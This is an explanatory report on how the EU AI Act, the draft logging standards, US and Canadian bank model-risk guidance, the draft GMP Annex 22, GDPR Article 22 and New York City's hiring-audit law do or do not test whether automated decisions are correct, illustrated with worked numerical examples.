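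Providers must keep the logs they control for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months, according to activeMind.legal's *Article 19*. activeMind.legal gives the same minimum for deployers under Article 26. Other EU or national law, especially data-protection law, can change the period. Financial institutions keep these logs with the documents that financial law already requires. The Act's ten-year period applies to the provider's technical documentation, not to logs.

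Six months can be too short to find out whether a decision was right. If a lender deletes its logs after six months and a borrower defaults after twelve, the lender knows the outcome but can no longer reconstruct the decision. The word "appropriate" arguably requires the lender to keep the logs longer, but the lender is the first to decide whether it does.

Deployers' other duties include following the provider's instructions, assigning competent people to oversee the system, managing input data and monitoring operation, according to the summary in the European Commission's *Article 26*. A bank meets the monitoring duty by following the governance rules in financial law.

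Article 72, on monitoring after sale, is the closest the Act comes to requiring periodic inspection. Providers must collect and analyse data on how their systems perform to evaluate whether they still meet the Act's requirements. One of those requirements, in Article 15, is an appropriate level of accuracy, which the provider must declare in the instructions for use. The Act doesn't set an accuracy figure, sample size or inspection interval.

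Providers may also lack the outcome data they would need to check a model's accuracy. For example, a vendor that sells a hiring model to 200 employers can measure its accuracy only if those employers send back their results, and even then only for the people they hired.

### Why these duties do not apply yet

The high-risk rules were due to start on August 2, 2026, but Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. According to Lewis Silkin (2026), the regulation took effect on July 27. Stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those for hiring, now have until December 2, 2027. Systems built into products that already have EU safety rules have until August 2, 2028. Article 72 monitoring checks compliance with the same requirements, so in practice it can't start until they apply.

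Some systems may be exempt for longer. According to Cooley, a provider that lawfully sold at least one unit of a model before the deadline can keep selling that model without new obligations as long as its design doesn't materially change. A hiring model that reaches the market in November 2027 could therefore remain exempt from the logging rules for years. Auditors similarly carry forward last year's test of an unchanged program, but this exemption doesn't require the system to have ever been tested. For systems meant for public authorities, the exemption ends on August 2, 2030.

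The delay happened mainly because the technical standards weren't ready. The Act's requirements are broad, and a harmonised standard turns them into detailed instructions. A provider that follows one gets a "presumption of conformity", meaning authorities assume it has met the matching legal requirement unless someone shows otherwise.

The Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for these standards in May 2023. They missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) then announced exceptional measures aimed at making the standards available by the end of 2026. These include a small drafting group for six of the most delayed texts.

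By late October 2026 they had produced one standard, on quality management, which covers how a provider organises its work. According to Digital Policy Alert, it took legal effect on October 14, when the EU's Official Journal published the reference to it. The two standards on logging were still in development.

### What the two draft logging standards contain

The international draft, ISO/IEC 24970, covers how to engineer logs. The European draft, prEN 18229-1, builds on it and connects it to Article 12. According to Smith (2026, *Two standards, one architecture*), the work was deliberately divided this way to avoid developing the same specification twice.

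Under CEN's *prEN ISO/IEC 24970*, the 2025 draft of the international text, the organisation uses its own risk assessment to decide which events to detect and which to log. It must explain and justify those choices in the technical documentation. The draft groups the triggers for a log entry under ordinary operation, automated monitoring and human oversight. These triggers include software errors, outlier inputs, inputs outside the system's intended domain, signs of unwanted bias, and model drift.

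The missed discount on the filter invoice would not trigger any of these by itself. The draft defines an error as a discrepancy between a computed value and the true or correct one, which fits the missed discount, but only once somebody has found the correct value. The draft also acknowledges that developers can't fully know what is worth logging until a system is running.

CEN's *prEN 18229-1* defines the traceability that logs should provide under Article 12 as the ability to reconstruct enough of a system's behaviour to verify that it matched the version placed on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. A hiring model that wrongly rejects qualified nurses could meet both conditions if it is the version placed on the market and is screening job applicants, as the provider intended.

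Other parts of the draft are more useful for finding wrong answers. Its examples of events include changes in prediction accuracy, so a provider that measures accuracy could record a drop as an event. Its definition of an event also includes an expected change that doesn't happen. This would cover the supplier whose monthly bills stopped arriving, if somebody had told the system to expect them.

The draft also improves on the six-month minimum. If a possible harm is irreversible, the provider has to plan for logs to last until people can identify the harm and attribute it. A hospital model whose mistakes take two years to appear would need at least two years of logs. The condition would not apply to reversible harms, such as a missed discount.

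Smith reported in June 2026 that the international standard had reached its final draft and that the European one had gone out for comment. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), from Luxembourg, still listed both as under development in July. The catalogue entry for the European draft gives a publication date of May 30, 2027. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission then has to review the text before a reference in the Official Journal can give it legal effect. If the standard is published on that date, providers will have about six months before the December 2027 deadline, minus the time the review takes. Companies can use the drafts as guides now, but following them doesn't yet give them a presumption of conformity.

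### Bank supervisors in the United States and Canada

Long before the AI Act, bank supervisors asked whether models were accurate, because a bank that misjudges its borrowers can fail. The Federal Reserve's April 2026 guidance, SR 26-2, covers validation, which checks whether a model's design and data suit its purpose; outcomes analysis, which compares the model's predictions with what later happened; and ongoing monitoring, which looks for signs that the model has stopped working.

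Outcomes analysis is the part that can expose a model-level error. Suppose a bank's model predicts that 3% of a group of 10,000 borrowers, or 300 people, will default, but 390 do. If defaults were independent, the standard deviation would be √(10,000 × 0.03 × 0.97), or about 17, so the result is more than five standard deviations too high. The prediction was wrong for these borrowers, even if the program is unchanged and the log is complete. Defaults are not independent, because a factory closure can ruin many households at once, so the result is weaker evidence of a model error than this calculation implies, but the bank would still have to explain the 90 extra defaults.

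SR 26-2 is guidance, so a bank doesn't break the law merely by departing from it. The Federal Reserve excluded fixed-rule software from its scope, along with generative and agentic AI. For example, the guidance covers a statistical credit score, but not a written rule that refuses every applicant below a certain income or a language model that summarises the application for a loan officer.

Michigan's MiDAS weakens the case for leaving out fixed rules, because anyone could have read its rule, yet 93% of the accusations it produced were false. Leaving out such rules makes more sense if the danger is a model nobody can read. Comparing MiDAS's accusations with payslips is effectively outcomes analysis. The AI Act has a similar gap. It defines an AI system as one that infers how to produce its outputs, so a program that only applies rules written by people probably doesn't qualify.

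Canada's banking supervisor, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions, published Guideline E-23 in September 2025, and it takes effect on May 1, 2027. The guideline's definition of a model includes AI and machine-learning methods, with no exception for generative ones. It also includes methods based on judgemental assumptions, which could cover some expert-written rules. Institutions are to keep an inventory of their models, rate each by risk, and match the depth and frequency of review to that rating.

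A bank that operates in both countries could therefore have to validate a language model for its Canadian supervisor even though the American guidance doesn't cover it. E-23 is also principles-based guidance and doesn't set a maximum error rate. A bank could rate a model as low risk and rarely review it, so E-23's effect depends heavily on whether the supervisor challenges the rating.

### The draft rule for medicine manufacturers

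The most demanding text on correctness is Annex 22, a draft addition to the EU's rules on good manufacturing practice, which govern how companies make medicines. The European Commission published it for comment in July 2025, and it was still a draft in 2026.

A manufacturer would first describe the input sample space, which is the full range of data the model will receive in use, including rare variations. It would divide that range into subgroups where relevant and choose test cases that represent them. The test cases must be separate from the training data and have verified labels. Before testing, the manufacturer would set the results the model must achieve, which must be at least as good as those of the process the model replaces.

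That last condition partly settles how many errors to tolerate, which COSO left to each organisation. To meet it, the manufacturer also has to measure how well its human inspectors were performing. In a hypothetical test, human inspectors catch 850 of 1,000 defective vials, and a model catches 900. The next table splits the model's result by type of glass.

| Type of glass | Defective vials in the test | Caught by the model | Share caught |
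|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 800 | 760 | 95% |
| Amber | 200 | 140 | 70% |
| All | 1,000 | 900 | 90% |

The model does better than the inspectors overall and would pass if only the overall figure counted. If the manufacturer also requires 85% for each type of glass, the model fails on amber, and the company would have to improve it or have people inspect the amber vials.

Once the model is in use, the application would log a confidence score with each classification. When confidence is low, the model should return "undecided" instead of a classification. The manufacturer would also monitor whether new inputs still fall within the sample space it tested, so it should recheck this when the bottle supplier changes. The filter company uses the same confidence thresholds and input checks, and they have the same weaknesses here.

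The 2025 draft defines critical uses as those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data reliability. For these uses, it allows only models that don't change during use and always return the same output for the same input, and it rules out generative AI and language models. In less critical uses, a qualified person has to make sure the output is suitable. The case of Purolea, the Michigan company whose AI agents wrote its drug specifications without proper review, shows that the drafters had reason for concern. European regulators were reconsidering the exclusion in 2026, so the final text may treat these models differently.

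### Rights for the people affected

Data-protection law focuses on the person who receives the decision. Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly serious effects on them. There are exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and specific laws. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must still let the person obtain human intervention, state their view and contest the decision.

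In a 2023 case about the German credit bureau SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score can itself count as such a decision if a lender relies heavily on the score. A bank therefore can't avoid the rule just by having an employee pass the score along.

This right can correct a wrong decision, but it is a poor way to find out how many decisions are wrong. If a lender wrongly refuses 1,000 people and 50 of them object, the other 950 refusals stand even if a reviewer corrects all 50. People also need a reason to suspect a mistake before they complain, and refusal letters seldom give them one.

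### Whether anyone comes to inspect

New York City's Local Law 144 is one of the few laws on business algorithms old enough to have an enforcement record. The city began enforcing it in July 2023. It covers tools that score or classify job applicants and substantially assist in hiring. Employers must have an independent auditor test the tool for bias within the year before they use it. They must also publish a summary of the results and notify applicants.

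The audit compares selection rates. If a tool selects 30% of men and 24% of women, the impact ratio for women is 24 ÷ 30, or 0.8. The comparison can reveal a serious problem, but it doesn't test whether the tool picks good employees. A tool that chose applicants at random would score close to 1.0 for every large group, even though it would be useless for hiring. The law also doesn't set a minimum ratio.

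In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of how New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had enforced the city's law on automated hiring tools. The department had received only two complaints about these tools. It had reviewed 32 companies and identified one case of non-compliance, but the auditors found at least 17 instances of potential non-compliance among the same companies. The auditors also tested the city's helpline, and 75% of their calls about hiring tools never reached the right department.

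The two complaints were weak evidence that employers were following the law. An applicant who never receives a notice has no way of knowing that software made the choice, so the employers who break the law most completely are the least likely to attract complaints. An inspector who waits for complaints can miss these employers, just as a company that checks only the clerks' queue can miss errors outside it.

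For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had students check the websites of 391 employers and found 18 bias audits and 13 notices to applicants. They could not conclude that the other employers had broken the law, because employers decide for themselves whether their tools fall under it and don't have to publish that decision. Without a register of tools, nobody could say how many audits there should have been. The study covers only one city's law, and the EU's authorities may do better, but they will also need to know which systems exist before they can ask for the logs.

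### Which rules test whether decisions are right?

| Rule | Does it require comparing outputs with right answers? | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 12, 19 and 26 on logs | No. Records of relevant events, for at least six months | Applies from December 2, 2027 or August 2, 2028 |
| AI Act, Articles 15 and 72 | Partly. The provider declares accuracy and monitors performance, with no set figure or interval | In practice, the same dates |
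| ISO/IEC 24970 and prEN 18229-1 | No, though a log can record measured accuracy | Drafts when last reported |
| SR 26-2 | Yes, through outcomes analysis | Issued, non-binding, excludes generative and agentic AI |
| E-23 | Yes, through validation and monitoring in proportion to risk | Published, takes effect May 1, 2027 |
| Annex 22 | Yes, on labelled test cases and by subgroup | Draft |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Only for people who contest a decision | In force |
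| New York City's Local Law 144 | No. It compares selection rates between groups | In force, weakly enforced |

The most demanding rules on correctness are either non-binding or not yet in effect, and two of them, Annex 22 and SR 26-2, exclude language models. If Annex 22 keeps its exclusion, manufacturers may not use a language model for critical work, which a cautious regulator could defend as a safety measure. Under SR 26-2, by contrast, banks may use language models as they like. It gives no guidance written for these models and relies on banks to develop their own.

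Leaving these models out is defensible. Rules written for stable models depend on the model staying the same after it is tested, but a vendor may replace a hosted model without notice. Many language model tasks also have no single right answer. Two good summaries of a loan application can differ in every sentence, so it isn't obvious how to define an error rate for summaries. Requiring banks to apply the old tests anyway might produce a lot of paperwork that proved very little. Guidance on agents written in early 2026 could also have been out of date within months.

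But the argument from varying outputs is weaker than it looks. Suppose one model always misreads the same 20 of 1,000 test invoices, and another has a 2% chance of misreading any invoice each time it runs. Both average 20 errors, and an inspector can measure both in the same way. The second is easier to improve. Running the first model three times leaves the same 20 errors, but if the second model's errors are independent between runs, the company can run it three times and take the majority answer. The chance that at least two runs are wrong is 3 × 0.02² − 2 × 0.02³, or about 0.12%.

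Drawing the line by task would make more sense. Where a language model fills in fields, sorts cases or picks an account code, people can establish the right answers, and Annex 22's method of labelled cases, subgroup limits and an "undecided" option would work with little change. A regulator would need to add repeated runs and a fresh test whenever the vendor changes the model. Where the model writes free text that nobody can mark as right or wrong, an exclusion from critical work is easier to justify. The AI Act already comes close to this, since its high-risk duties depend mainly on what a system is for. A language model that screens job applicants will have to keep the same logs as an older scoring model.
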